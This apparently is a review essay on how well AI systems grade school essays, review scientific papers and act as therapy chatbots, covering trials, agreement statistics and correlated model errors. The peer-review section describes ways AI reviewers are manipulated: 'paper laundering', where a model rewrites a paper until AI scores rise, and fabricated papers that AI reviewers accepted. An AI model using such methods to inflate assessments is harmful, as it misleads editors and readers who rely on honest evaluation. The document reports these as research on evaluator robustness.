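At least two-thirds of the models missed the human score by two points or more on the same 36 essays. They scored 24 of these lower than the raters had, and the median length of those essays was 674 words, about twice the median for the whole sample. They scored the other 12 higher, and the median length of those was 236 words. A panel of experienced teachers could regrade all 36 with plenty of time and no knowledge of either score. If the panel's scores were closer to the models', the original raters were probably going by length. If they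 were closer to the raters', the models were missing something that good long essays have. The panel may share the raters' habits, so a later outcome, such as how well the same students write a year on, would be another check.

The models are unlikely to be right about all 36 essays. Humans gave nearly two-thirds of these essays a 5 or 6, and models that hardly ever give those scores will underrate excellent work, whichever features determine their scores.

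### Other graders, other essays

Results elsewhere vary too much to support a general conclusion. Li and colleagues gathered 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025, in which agreement between language models and human raters, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. They didn't calculate an average because the studies reported their results too differently. Most of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which are now old models.

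A high kappa doesn't show that the model and the rater had the same reasons, either. In *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, Hua, Jiao and Song (2025) had seven models grade 30 emails that American students had written in Chinese. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.86 with one rater and 0.90 with the other, about the same as the 0.87 between the two raters. But the models' written reasons were no more similar to a rater's when the scores matched than when they were a point apart. The study was tiny, though, and people don't always write down their actual reasons.

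The most favourable evidence comes from No More Marking, a British company that sells assessments to schools. It first asked language models to mark each piece of writing, and they made baffling errors. It then switched to comparative judgement, in which a judge reads two pieces and picks the better one, and software turns many such choices into a scale. In its *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*, the AI judges agreed with 83% of 133,983 decisions by teachers. Christodoulou and Wheadon report in *The black box of AI assessment*, which the company published in April 2026, that two people agree about 85% of the time. They attribute most of the big disagreements to people pressing the wrong button or struggling with bad handwriting.

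Christodoulou and Wheadon acknowledge that a judge could be perfectly consistent and measure only length. Their 83% agreement would be easier to interpret alongside the result of judging by word count alone. If length tracked quality in these essays as closely as it tracked scores in Rangel and Davalos's sample, always picking the longer essay would match people's choices about three-quarters of the time. The AI judges' scores also rose with age, quickly at first and then more slowly, as expected, but older children write more too. Christodoulou and Wheadon say they can't think of any way to trick the AI judges into giving a top mark. They plan to test this with deliberate attacks, which will provide better evidence.

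Texas has used a program to score written answers on its school tests since late 2023, and schools can challenge the scores. The state developed the program from 3,000 responses that had gone through two rounds of human scoring, aiming to match the score a human would have given (Texas Tribune, 2024). *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that the state received 64,489 requests to rescore written answers on reading tests in spring 2026, nearly three times as many as the year before. Humans did all the rescoring, and more than 13,300 scores went up.

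Many of the schools were worried about the computer, but humans had originally given 42% of the corrected scores. The Texas Education Agency sends at least 25% of responses to human scorers. If the actual share was close to 25%, a human-scored response was about 2.2 times as likely to be corrected as a computer-scored one ((42/25) / (58/75)). This doesn't show that the humans were worse scorers, because they may have had the harder responses and schools chose which scores to challenge. A fair comparison would need the number of human scores and the number of computer scores that schools challenged.

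The new score is also one more human opinion. If schools challenge the scores that look too low, a second reader will raise some of them simply because readers often disagree. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), a fuller copy of the same report, adds that fewer than 0.5% of all written answers on the reading tests changed. That figure is reassuring only if the unchallenged scores were right.

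### Writing, judging and scoring

These results don't show that writing is shallow. The scoring programs didn't write anything. BABEL did write essays, but only other programs scored them highly. If Hanson is right about the median student, many real essays are little more than familiar words in a familiar order, but we can't test that with a score that follows length.

Judging writing also seems to take more than checking surface features. A teacher can see that a BABEL essay is nonsense, and surface features barely predicted the university markers' marks. The combined AI systems in the OpRaise project reached kappas of only 0.61, 0.42 and 0.33 with those markers, though markers often disagree with one another too. A teacher also has to explain a mark to the student and defend it if someone complains. *Principles of AI use in marking*, from England's exams regulator Ofqual, repeats that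 using AI as the only means of deciding a student's mark breaks Ofqual's rules.

The shallow part of essay grading is scoring sincere school essays on a six-point scale so that other raters mostly agree. A word count and a few hundred scored examples are enough for that, at least for essays like those in Rangel and Davalos's sample. Such scores might be good enough for comparing the average results of large groups of pupils, but they are much riskier to use once the pupils know how they are calculated. Christodoulou and Wheadon warn that if an AI rewards long-windedness, teachers will eventually teach it. Weak writers would then write as much as strong ones, and word count would no longer predict the scores that raters give.

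## Peer review: one role with several functions

Before publishing research, journals and conferences usually put it through peer review, in which editors ask a few researchers in the same field to read it, write a report and often give it a score. Computer-science conferences review full papers much as journals do, and they have become the main testing ground for AI reviewers because they are running short of human ones. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026.

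A reviewer's score is much like an essay mark, but authors, editors and readers also rely on peer review for other things.

| What people rely on peer review for | What would show that it works |
|---|---|
| Scoring the paper | Scores agree with those of other experts and with how the work later turns out |
| Finding errors | Reviewers catch mistakes that someone else knows are there |
| Improving the paper | The revised paper is better than the draft |
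| Deciding what gets published | Readers get sounder and more important papers than they otherwise would |
| Answering for the decision | Someone can defend it, and has something to lose if it was careless |

A machine may do one of these functions well and another badly, so "AI reviews papers as well as people do" is five separate claims. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, object that researchers have mostly measured how closely a model's scores and comments resemble people's, which tests none of the five very well. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) raises the deeper problem that nobody has a valid standard for a good review, so better models can't by themselves establish that AI review is reliable. The lack of a standard is a serious problem for scores but less so for finding errors, because researchers can put an error into a paper and see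 who finds it.

### Two committees for the same papers

The less consistent human reviewers are, the easier it is for a model to match them. NeurIPS, another of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice sent the same submissions to two independently staffed committees. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) reports that one committee rejected 49.5% of the papers the other accepted in 2014, and 50.6% in 2021. If each committee had accepted a random quarter of the papers, the figure would have been about 75%. The committees therefore agreed much more than they would have by chance, but a paper that one accepted still had only about an even chance with the other.

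*Decision System Engineering* treats a committee as a device that averages its reviewers' scores and accepts every paper above a cut-off. At NeurIPS, the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55 to 0.59. That correlation alone is enough to produce the disagreement, since the model predicts 48.1% for 2014 and about 49% for 2021. The model doesn't explain why the scores differed. Some reviewers may have been careless or wanted different things from a paper.

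Individual reviewers are less consistent than committees. If the scores of two reviewers correlate at ρ, then the averages of two separate panels of k reviewers correlate at

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Earlier research estimated ρ at about 0.34, which implies a correlation of 0.61 for panels of three. A correlation of 0.57, in the middle of the NeurIPS range, implies a ρ of about 0.31. A model can therefore match a human reviewer by correlating with another reviewer at only about 0.3, well below the agreement ceiling of about 0.56.

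### Eight models are not eight reviewers

Models now reach that standard. Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, tested eight models from different families on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. A single model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's as well as another human's did, and Kimi K3 did best. Together, however, the eight models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers.

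The reason is that the models tend to be wrong about the same papers. Suppose that each reviewer's score is the right score plus an error. All the errors have a variance of 1, and the errors of any two reviewers correlate at c. The variance of the error in the average of n scores is then

(1 + (n − 1)c) / n

Mueller found that the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. To see what that does, let c be 0.1 for people and 0.3 for models. (These two values are only an illustration.)

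| Panel | Variance of the error in its average score |
|---|---|
| One person, or one model | 1.00 |
| Three people | 0.40 |
| Eight people | 0.21 |
| Eight models | 0.39 |
| A thousand models | 0.30 |

One model is exactly as accurate as one person here, so a test of individual reviewers would find no difference. But averaging removes only the errors that reviewers don't share, and the models share more of theirs. The average of eight models is about as accurate as the average of three people, and no number of models can match the average of five people, which has an error variance of 0.28.

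When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but agreed no better with people's, according to a summary of the study in Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026). Mueller tried six remedies, such as using more varied models and discouraging conformity, but none both restored independent judgement and improved the scores.

An earlier comparison was less favourable even to single models. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which AI reviewers built on GPT-5.1 and Claude assessed 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The AI scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only at 0.15 with human scores, about half the correlation a second human reviewer would achieve. Mueller's models may have done better because they were newer, though the samples also differ greatly in size.

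The AI reports also resembled one another. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, and like ELIZA's fillers, it would fit almost any input. The most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1% of papers. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets one writer against thousands, and individual professors probably have favorite questions too. But a conference that sent all its papers to one model would get every review from the same writer.

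### What moves a model's score

Baumann and colleagues also tested whether authors could raise their scores without doing any more science. They gave a language model the source text of a paper and an AI review of it, asked the model to rewrite the paper, and sent the new version back to the AI reviewers. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points, on a scale where human reviewers' scores averaged 4.3. The researchers call this paper laundering. It doesn't require hidden instructions to the reviewer or break any conference's rules, since authors may use AI to improve their writing.

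Some of the gain may be deserved, because clarity makes a paper better. Human reviewers may also reward polish. Spangher and colleagues predicted acceptance at ICLR from superficial features with an AUC of 0.690, which is a useful crude baseline for AI reviewers. At ICLR 2026, many reviewers submitted reviews apparently written by a model. On the 8,015 papers with at least one such review and at least one human review, the AI scores predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.710, compared with 0.822 for the human scores.

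So the AI scores did barely better than a list of superficial features. The comparison is rough, because the papers were different and the list had the advantage of being trained on past decisions. The gap between human and AI scores also somewhat overstates the humans' advantage. Only 21% of all reviews were AI-generated, so the human average usually included more reviews, and the people who made the decisions had read those reviews.

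Fabricating a paper can be a much more effective way to get past AI reviewers than laundering a real one. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI reviewers accepted 82% of fabricated papers in the most successful set-up.

A model can also detect a problem without changing the score much. *PaperAnchor* (2026) describes a test with wrong numbers planted in 60 recent papers. The AI reviewers' reports quoted the wrong numbers, but five wrong numbers in one paper lowered its score by less than 3.5 points out of 100. The doctors who rated Hodgkin's biopsies had a similar difficulty, and the same remedy might work here. The model would list the problems, and a formula would turn the list into a score.

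Models also disagree about where the pass mark should be. In Baumann and colleagues' test, GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude gave 6.1, both far more generous than people. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, found the same generosity towards research ideas. Scientists marked weak hypotheses harshly, but the models tested as judges, which are now old, put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. A small open-weight model trained on the scientists' own preferences did better, agreeing with them more than reviewers agree with one another. Goldberg's formulas had done something similar for psychologists.

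Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, found the opposite fault. Four models reviewed 200 articles that journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* had published in 2026, and 75.6% of the reviews recommended major revision or rejection. That rate is limited evidence of a fault, because human reviewers often ask for major revisions to papers that they later approve, and publication doesn't prove that a paper is sound. The differences between models are more worrying. One recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles and another for 100%, and an editor learns nothing from a verdict that is the same for every paper.

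Scoring a paper about as well as one other reviewer therefore looks fairly shallow, because the standard is low and superficial features predict the decision fairly well. But this doesn't show that judging a paper is shallow. The two NeurIPS committees agreed on far more papers than they would have by chance, and people's scores predicted decisions better than the AI scores or the superficial features.

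### Finding errors

Planting errors in a paper gives a known set of correct answers to check a review against, which scores don't provide. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. In the seven cases they all missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. To notice that, a reviewer has to know what a paper of that kind should contain.

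Hamroun planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of the published articles. The four models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of these flaws, so a model that sends nearly every paper back for revision may still miss the flaw that warrants revision.

Teo and colleagues built a larger test, with 1,164 contradictions inserted into versions of 257 papers from AI conferences. A language model mapped each paper as a network of claims, evidence and methods, then picked statements at different distances from the main claim and replaced each with one that contradicted the original. Reviewing systems caught a larger share of the contradictions close to the main claim, where a reviewer should be most alert.

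However, some of these contradictions may be easy to catch without following the paper's argument. Human raters checked a sample of 50 and judged that 34% did not fit coherently with the sentences around them. Catching one that doesn't fit is weaker evidence of understanding than catching a flaw in an experiment's design.

The little evidence available suggests that people do poorly on such tests. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. GPT-4, now a very old model, could identify some flaws of this kind. We can't infer from one experiment how often reviewers miss errors in general, and this flaw may have been unusually hard to see. Still, an AI reviewer that finds 60% of planted flaws is not obviously worse than the people it would replace.

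The best models now seem clearly better than people at finding at least one kind of error. Gomenyuk (2026), writing on the Russian science site N + 1, reports that language models outperformed people in a test of finding methodological errors in clinical studies, with Claude Opus 5.5 scoring 99%. The computational biologist Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, accepts that AI is good at spotting errors. But Li says an experiment that planted errors in clinical trials had little in common with ordinary reviewing in the life sciences, where a paper doesn't arrive with a known number of deliberate mistakes.

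Models that share errors make a poor scoring panel, but they can still work well together at finding mistakes. Averaging their scores keeps the errors they share, while a mistake in a paper is found as long as one model catches it. Suppose two models each catch 70% of mistakes. Together they will catch 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91% if their catches are independent, but only 70% if they always catch the same ones.

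Real systems fall in between. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) compared six of them on astrophysics papers and found correlations of 0.2 to 0.54 between the errors that any two caught. In Litvak's test, the other systems found 22 of the 29 errors that the best one missed. But an editor who pools eight systems will also pool their false alarms, which Litvak didn't count. If each system raises five baseless objections to a paper and few of them overlap, the author gets nearly 40.

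Some failures are almost impossible for any reviewer to find from the paper alone. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites an audit of research produced by AI systems, some of it with hidden methodological failures. The audit was 53.7% accurate with only the manuscript, on a balanced set of cases where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to 81.5% with the records of how the work was done. Human reviewers rarely see such records. An editor who wants to find more errors might gain more by asking authors for their code and logs than by adding another reviewer.

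Finding errors can take real knowledge of methods and statistics, and the best models' success at it is decent evidence that they have some of that knowledge. The evidence that they can judge whether an idea is new or important is much weaker, because it is easier to test a model by inserting a wrong number into a paper than by making the paper's idea unimportant.

### Improving the paper

The largest trial of AI reviewing took place at AAAI-26, a major conference on artificial intelligence. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that each of the 22,977 papers sent for full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system examined a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn. It could run code to check the mathematics and search the web for related work. It then drafted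 a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The system produced all the reviews in less than a day, and each cost under a dollar.

Authors, reviewers and senior committee members then filled in 5,834 questionnaires about individual human and AI reviews, rating their agreement with statements about each review on a scale from −2 to +2. The AI reviews did better on six of the nine criteria. These are their five largest advantages and all three of their disadvantages.

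| Criterion | Which reviews did better | Difference in average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | AI | 0.67 |
| Raising points not considered before | AI | 0.61 |
| Suggesting better presentation | AI | 0.54 |
| Suggesting better research design | AI | 0.49 |
| Thoroughness | AI | 0.48 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | Human | 0.38 |
| Not containing technical errors | Human | 0.22 |
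| Not making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | Human | 0.11 |

Responding was voluntary, and different people judged the two kinds of review. Authors filled in 65% of the questionnaires about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. That makes the averages harder to compare, but it can't explain the result, because authors preferred AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

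Authors also had a reason to rate the AI reviews more kindly, because those reviews gave no score or recommendation, whereas the human reviewers helped decide whether the paper was accepted. But this can't fully explain the ratings either, since authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough.

Of the committee members who answered, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said its review had changed their view of the paper.

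*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI with stronger human reviewers. Harvard's rapidPeer service pays outside experts well to write long, constructive reports on drafts before authors send them to a journal. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their report's quality as high or very high. King and Worthington took all 134 reports, on 124 papers, and had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same papers twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and once with a custom prompt and web search.

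GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the human and AI reports overall and in up to seven areas, such as theory, methods, communication and sources. It compared each pair in both orders, and a report won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). Three former editors of leading journals also judged ten pairs each, without knowing that a model had written one report in every pair.

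*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI report every time and that the editors preferred it in 26 of their 30 judgements. Choosing at random would give 26 or more about once in 30,000 attempts. The AI reports also made about a third as many incorrect claims about the papers as the human reports did, and cited no invented sources. They were still preferred among reports of similar length, and when King and Worthington had the human reports rewritten in the AI's style, so it is hard to attribute the result to length and fluent prose.

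These results don't show that the AI reports would improve a paper more. The rate of incorrect claims is the closest measure of that, because a false criticism wastes an author's time. The preferences are less direct evidence. GPT-5.5 made its main comparison from the two reports alone, although the AI report still won at least 132 of 134 pairs when GPT-5.5 also had the paper. Li objects that editors who haven't read a paper as closely as its authors or reviewers can't judge the scientific depth of a report on it. Collins's repeat of his physics game lends that objection some support, because markers from outside the field could hardly tell specialists from social scientists.

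King and Worthington say they did not measure how much the papers improved. A journal could do so by giving each author either an AI or a human report at random, then asking experts to compare the revision with the draft without knowing which kind of report the author received.

Other preference studies have had mixed results. King and Worthington mention two. In one, which covered 119 *BMJ Open* manuscripts, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the other, which covered 40 cardiology manuscripts, two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. Li describes another study, in which authors rated human reviews better on everything except clarity and politeness. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms of papers from the *Nature* family of journals, and GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% against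 48.2% for the top human reviewer.

The same study found that AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for human reviewers. Mueller found that the eight models, even together, missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. But if two people rarely make the same criticism, a second human reviewer would probably have missed even more of them. Mueller's main count also excludes valid points that only the models raised.

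Models can also improve the human reports. Kim and colleagues describe a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025 in which some reviewers received automated feedback. About 27% of the reviewers who received it revised their reviews, and judges who didn't know which version was new found the revised reviews more informative.

The best models probably already advise authors at least as well as the average reviewer does. Advice is also the safest function to give to a model, because an author can ignore a bad suggestion. But giving advice is not obviously a shallow task, since detailed and mostly correct comments on the methods of 124 varied papers are hard to produce from a few stock phrases.

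### Deciding what gets published

Editors and conference chairs make the decision, usually after reading several reviews. Mueller's study also tried nine AI systems in this role. Newsroom America reports that all nine disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the original human reviews. Some of this gap was inevitable, because the conference had used the human reviews to decide. The NeurIPS experiments also make clear that a decision can differ from the conference's without being wrong.

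The best experiment on a real conference's decisions comes from ICML 2026, which had two policies on language models. One banned reviewers from using them. The other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to assess a paper or draft the review. The organisers randomly assigned a policy to the papers and reviewers for which either was acceptable. Kim and colleagues found almost no difference in the outcome between the two policies.

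| | One policy | The other policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence | 3.57 | 3.55 |

Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, and the area chairs who oversaw the process rated them very slightly higher.

This is good evidence about the policies but much weaker evidence about the models, because many reviewers ignored the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one prohibited use. An AI-text detector classed 52.2% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 37.0% under the permissive policy.

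By that measure, the policy changed how reviewers wrote only about 15 reviews in 100. If using a model to write a paper's reviews changed its chance of acceptance by three percentage points, acceptance rates under the two policies would differ by 0.15 × 3, or about half a point, which is roughly what Kim and colleagues observed. Reviewers' own accounts imply a bigger contrast, since 91.5% of those under the permissive policy said they had used a model, but much of that was permitted help with reading and polishing. Neither policy allowed a model to judge a paper, so even if everyone had obeyed, the experiment could not have shown what happens when models do the judging.

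Some proposals would give models a larger part in the decision. King and Worthington suggest that journals could publish an official prompt and require authors to submit the resulting AI review, with a letter explaining any remaining disagreements. Turner describes how an editor could read this submission alongside a second AI review generated with a secret prompt and call in people for the hard cases.

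This would probably improve many papers before anyone had to read them. But an author who revises a paper until the official reviewer rates it well is doing much what Baumann and colleagues did when they laundered papers. The secret prompt offers some protection, but less than a human reviewer would, because models tend to make the same errors, and a paper tuned to get a good review from one may well get a good review from another. An editor could test this by sending a sample of the revised papers to people who see neither AI review.

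Turner argues that the decision itself should stay with an accountable person because it is a judgement about what a field should read. That is a reason to want a person to decide, but it doesn't show that people decide well, and the fact that two committees shared half their choices is some reason to doubt it. Nobody has yet shown that models would choose better or worse papers, because every comparison so far uses the human decision as the answer key. We can't yet say whether the task is shallow for this function.

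### Answering for the decision

A rejected author can complain to an editor, and the editor can ask the reviewer to explain. According to Baumann and colleagues, ICML went further and used watermarked PDFs to find reviewers who had fed papers to a language model after agreeing not to, then rejected 497 papers that those reviewers had submitted. A conference can't penalize a model in a comparable way, because the model has no submissions of its own.

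Detecting whether reviewers used a model is a poor substitute for finding out whether they stand behind their reviews. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that accountability depends on whether the reviewer understands the judgements in a report and can defend them. By this standard, a reviewer who has checked every point in a model's draft may be more accountable than one who carelessly wrote a short review without a model. An editor could test a reviewer's understanding by asking them to defend one criticism in conversation, without looking at the report.

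A model might also do well in that conversation, which would show that it can explain a judgement. But answering for a judgement also means bearing the consequences, and skill at reviewing doesn't determine who bears them. The journal has to name a person or accept the responsibility itself.

In ordinary journal reviewing, authors must reply to every comment, whether a person or an AI wrote it, and Li has seen an AI produce more than 30 bullet points on a single paper. Writing that many objections takes a human reviewer time, which discourages trivial ones. Authors at AAAI-26 thought well of the AI review, but they did not have to answer it point by point and may think less of it if they do.

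## Therapy chatbots: a convincing session and a recovered patient

Unlike peer review, therapy has an agreed measure of success, which is whether patients get better. Researchers had been measuring this for decades before language models existed, and some of the results had already raised doubts about how much a therapist's training matters.

In 1952 the psychologist Hans Eysenck reviewed the available studies and concluded that psychotherapy did not help people recover. Thousands of later studies contradict him. *Do clients train therapists to become eclectic and use the common factors?* reports an overall success rate of 67%, compared with 33% for untreated people over the same period. So therapy helps, but about half of the patients who improve during it would probably have improved without it. The success rate of a chatbot tested on similar people would also include patients who would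 have improved anyway.

### Everybody has won

Therapists can choose from over 400 kinds of therapy, each with its own account of what is wrong with the patient. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) teaches people to question anxious or hopeless thoughts and to face what they avoid, while psychodynamic therapy looks for unconscious conflicts. Yet in trials that compare them, different therapies often produce similar results. Researchers call this the dodo bird verdict, after the Dodo in *Alice in Wonderland*, who declares that "everybody has won, and all must have prizes".

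*Psychotherapy and Placebos* sets out the usual explanation, the common factors hypothesis, which is that therapies work mainly through the ingredients they share. *Does Disclosure About the Common Factors Affect Laypersons' Opinions* lists these as the therapist's empathy and positive regard, a good working alliance, and positive expectations on both sides. The alliance is the bond between therapist and patient, together with their agreement on what they are trying to do.

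If the hypothesis is right, much of what therapists learn about the causes of mental illness does little to help patients recover. But similar average outcomes are weak evidence for it. Two drugs can lower blood pressure equally well through different mechanisms, and two therapies can have the same average outcome if each works for a different half of the patients. The shared ingredients may also work only when combined with a specific technique. A therapist who offered warmth but no treatment the patient found credible would give the patient little reason to expect improvement.

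The verdict is also disputed. According to *Comparing Bona Fide Psychotherapies of Depression in Adults with Two Meta-Analytical Approaches*, some analyses that pooled many depression trials found cognitive therapy best, others favoured interpersonal therapy, and others found no difference. Part of the dispute is about which treatments to include. Because some trials used comparison treatments designed to fail, some researchers count only "bona fide" therapies, those with a clear rationale that their designers intended to work. This is fairer to the losing therapies, but it removes the comparisons that would show how much a serious rationale adds.

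*Placebo Groups in Research on the Effectiveness of ABA Therapeutic Techniques* rejects the general question of whether psychotherapy works, likening it to asking whether medicines work. On this view, it makes sense to ask whether paracetamol helps a headache, or whether gradual exposure to spiders helps a phobia of them, and the answers may differ a great deal even if the overall averages don't.

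### Professors as therapists

A more direct test is to give the therapist's job to people who lack the training. In *Specific vs Nonspecific Factors in Psychotherapy*, Strupp and Hadley (1979) had highly experienced therapists treat 15 college students, most of them anxious, depressed or withdrawn. College professors known for forming understanding relationships treated a similar group. On average, the professors' patients improved as much as the therapists' patients, and both groups did slightly better than the controls.

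With 15 patients in each group, though, a study will usually miss any difference smaller than about one standard deviation, which is larger than most estimates of therapy's total benefit. The professors also weren't typical laypeople, since Strupp and Hadley had picked them for one of the shared ingredients. They also warned that the averages hid large differences between individual patients.

Durlak (1979), in *Comparative Effectiveness of Paraprofessional and Professional Helpers*, reviewed 42 studies and concluded that helpers without professional training got results at least as good as those of professionals. He acknowledged that most of these helpers had done narrowly defined jobs with particular groups of clients. Critics replied that many of the studies were badly designed and used the word "professional" loosely.

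Later trials provide much stronger evidence. Richards and colleagues (2016) ran a trial of 440 adults with depression in England. Experienced psychotherapists gave half the patients CBT, while junior mental health workers with no professional training in therapy gave the other half behavioural activation, a simpler treatment that helps people plan and do rewarding things. A year later both groups averaged 8.4 on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. Patel and colleagues (2017) tested a similar treatment given by lay counsellors in Goa, India. After three months, 64% of the counsellors' patients were in remission, compared with 39% of those who got only an improved version of usual care.

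Experts designed the treatments these helpers delivered, and trained and supervised the helpers. The formula for Hodgkin's disease divided the work between expertise and routine in much the same way. So delivering a structured treatment for depression doesn't seem to take years of professional training, at least with patients someone has already screened. That doesn't make the work shallow, because no one has shown that a few surface features of what a patient says are enough to do it well.

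### Thirteen therapists and ChatGPT

Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *When ELIZA meets therapists*, tested whether a language model could write the kind of replies therapists give. They wrote 18 short descriptions of couples in difficulty and asked 13 therapists to reply to nine each. Other therapists in the group voted for the best replies. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, also wrote replies, and the research team chose the best of those. 830 Americans then read one randomly chosen reply to each description, rated it and guessed whether a therapist or ChatGPT had written it.

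The readers recognised the therapists' replies 56.1% of the time and ChatGPT's 51.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They also rated ChatGPT's replies higher, at 27.7 against 26.1 on a scale from 5 to 35. That difference averages about a third of a point on each of five seven-point questions, though Hatch and colleagues call it large.

Some of ChatGPT's advantage may come from surface features. Its replies were nearly twice as long as the therapists'. When Hatch and colleagues had software rate the replies, ChatGPT's advantages in empathy and connection were no longer statistically reliable after adjusting for length and parts of speech, though 36 replies are too few to settle the matter. ChatGPT's instructions also defined five qualities to aim for that closely matched the five the readers rated. The therapists knew what the contest was about but had less guidance on the criteria.

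Readers gave an average rating of 29.5 to replies they attributed to a therapist and 23.8 to those they attributed to ChatGPT. This gap is over three times as big as the one between replies that therapists actually wrote and those that ChatGPT wrote. Hatch and colleagues interpret it as a bias against machines. But readers rated each reply before guessing its author, so they may have attributed the replies they liked to humans.

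The study would have tested very little of the therapist's role even if the model had done perfectly. Someone had already worked out each couple's problem and described it in a paragraph. Nobody answered the reply, so nobody could misunderstand it, take offence or say they had already tried what it suggested. A couple therapist also has to notice if one partner is afraid of the other, which may show only in what that partner avoids saying. The readers, most of whom had never been in couple therapy, could judge only whether a reply looked helpful.

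Whole sessions are a better test than single replies, which can show a chatbot's empathy but not how consistently it adapts to the person. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, describes research that scored a chatbot's live sessions on a scale made for human therapists. The chatbot was very good at empathy but did not consistently adapt CBT techniques to the person it was talking to.

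### Therabot and the waiting list

A high score for a session does not show that a patient recovered. The best-known trial to measure recovery tested Therabot, a chatbot built on a language model that researchers at Dartmouth College trained further on dialogues written for the purpose. Heinz and colleagues, who published the trial in 2025, recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to receive access to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. For four weeks the users received daily prompts to chat, and for another four they could continue using it.

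National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* gives the average fall in depression scores on the PHQ-9.

| | After four weeks | After eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 6.13 | 7.93 |
| Waiting list | 2.63 | 4.22 |
| Difference | 3.50 | 3.71 |

Patients usually notice a fall of five points. The Therabot users also improved more on anxiety and worries about weight than people who were only waiting, by about 0.8 standard deviations after four weeks. These are good results, but after eight weeks the waiting group had improved more than half as much as the users.

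Users spent just over six hours with Therabot on average, according to *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, a summary from the team's own research centre, the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health. They rated their alliance with it about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a human therapist.

The National Elf Service points out that participants knew which group they were in, that they had volunteered for a trial of an AI, and that about 27% were already getting other treatment. People told to wait may also feel worse or put off seeking help elsewhere, which would make Therabot look better than it is.

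### A comparison that could tell

A waiting list controls for recovery that would have happened anyway, but not for the effects of daily attention, the hope of being helped, or six hours spent thinking about one's problems. To separate those effects from therapeutic skill, researchers need a comparison program that lacks the skill but that patients find just as friendly and believable and use for just as long. Suppose a large trial assigned patients to a therapy chatbot, this comparison program, a human therapist or a waiting list.

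| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All three kinds of conversation beat the waiting list by the same amount | The condition improves with any attentive contact |
| The chatbot and the therapist beat the comparison program by the same amount | The treatment takes skill, and the chatbot has it |
| Only the therapist beats the comparison program | The treatment takes skill, and the chatbot lacks it |

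Without the comparison program, a tie between chatbot and therapist could mean either of the first two.

The early trials did not control for the feeling of being listened to. In the first trial of Woebot, a CBT chatbot from before the age of language models, the other group got only written information, which is a better control than waiting but does not give people that feeling. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports that after two weeks Woebot had an advantage of about 0.44 standard deviations on depression and no significant advantage on anxiety.

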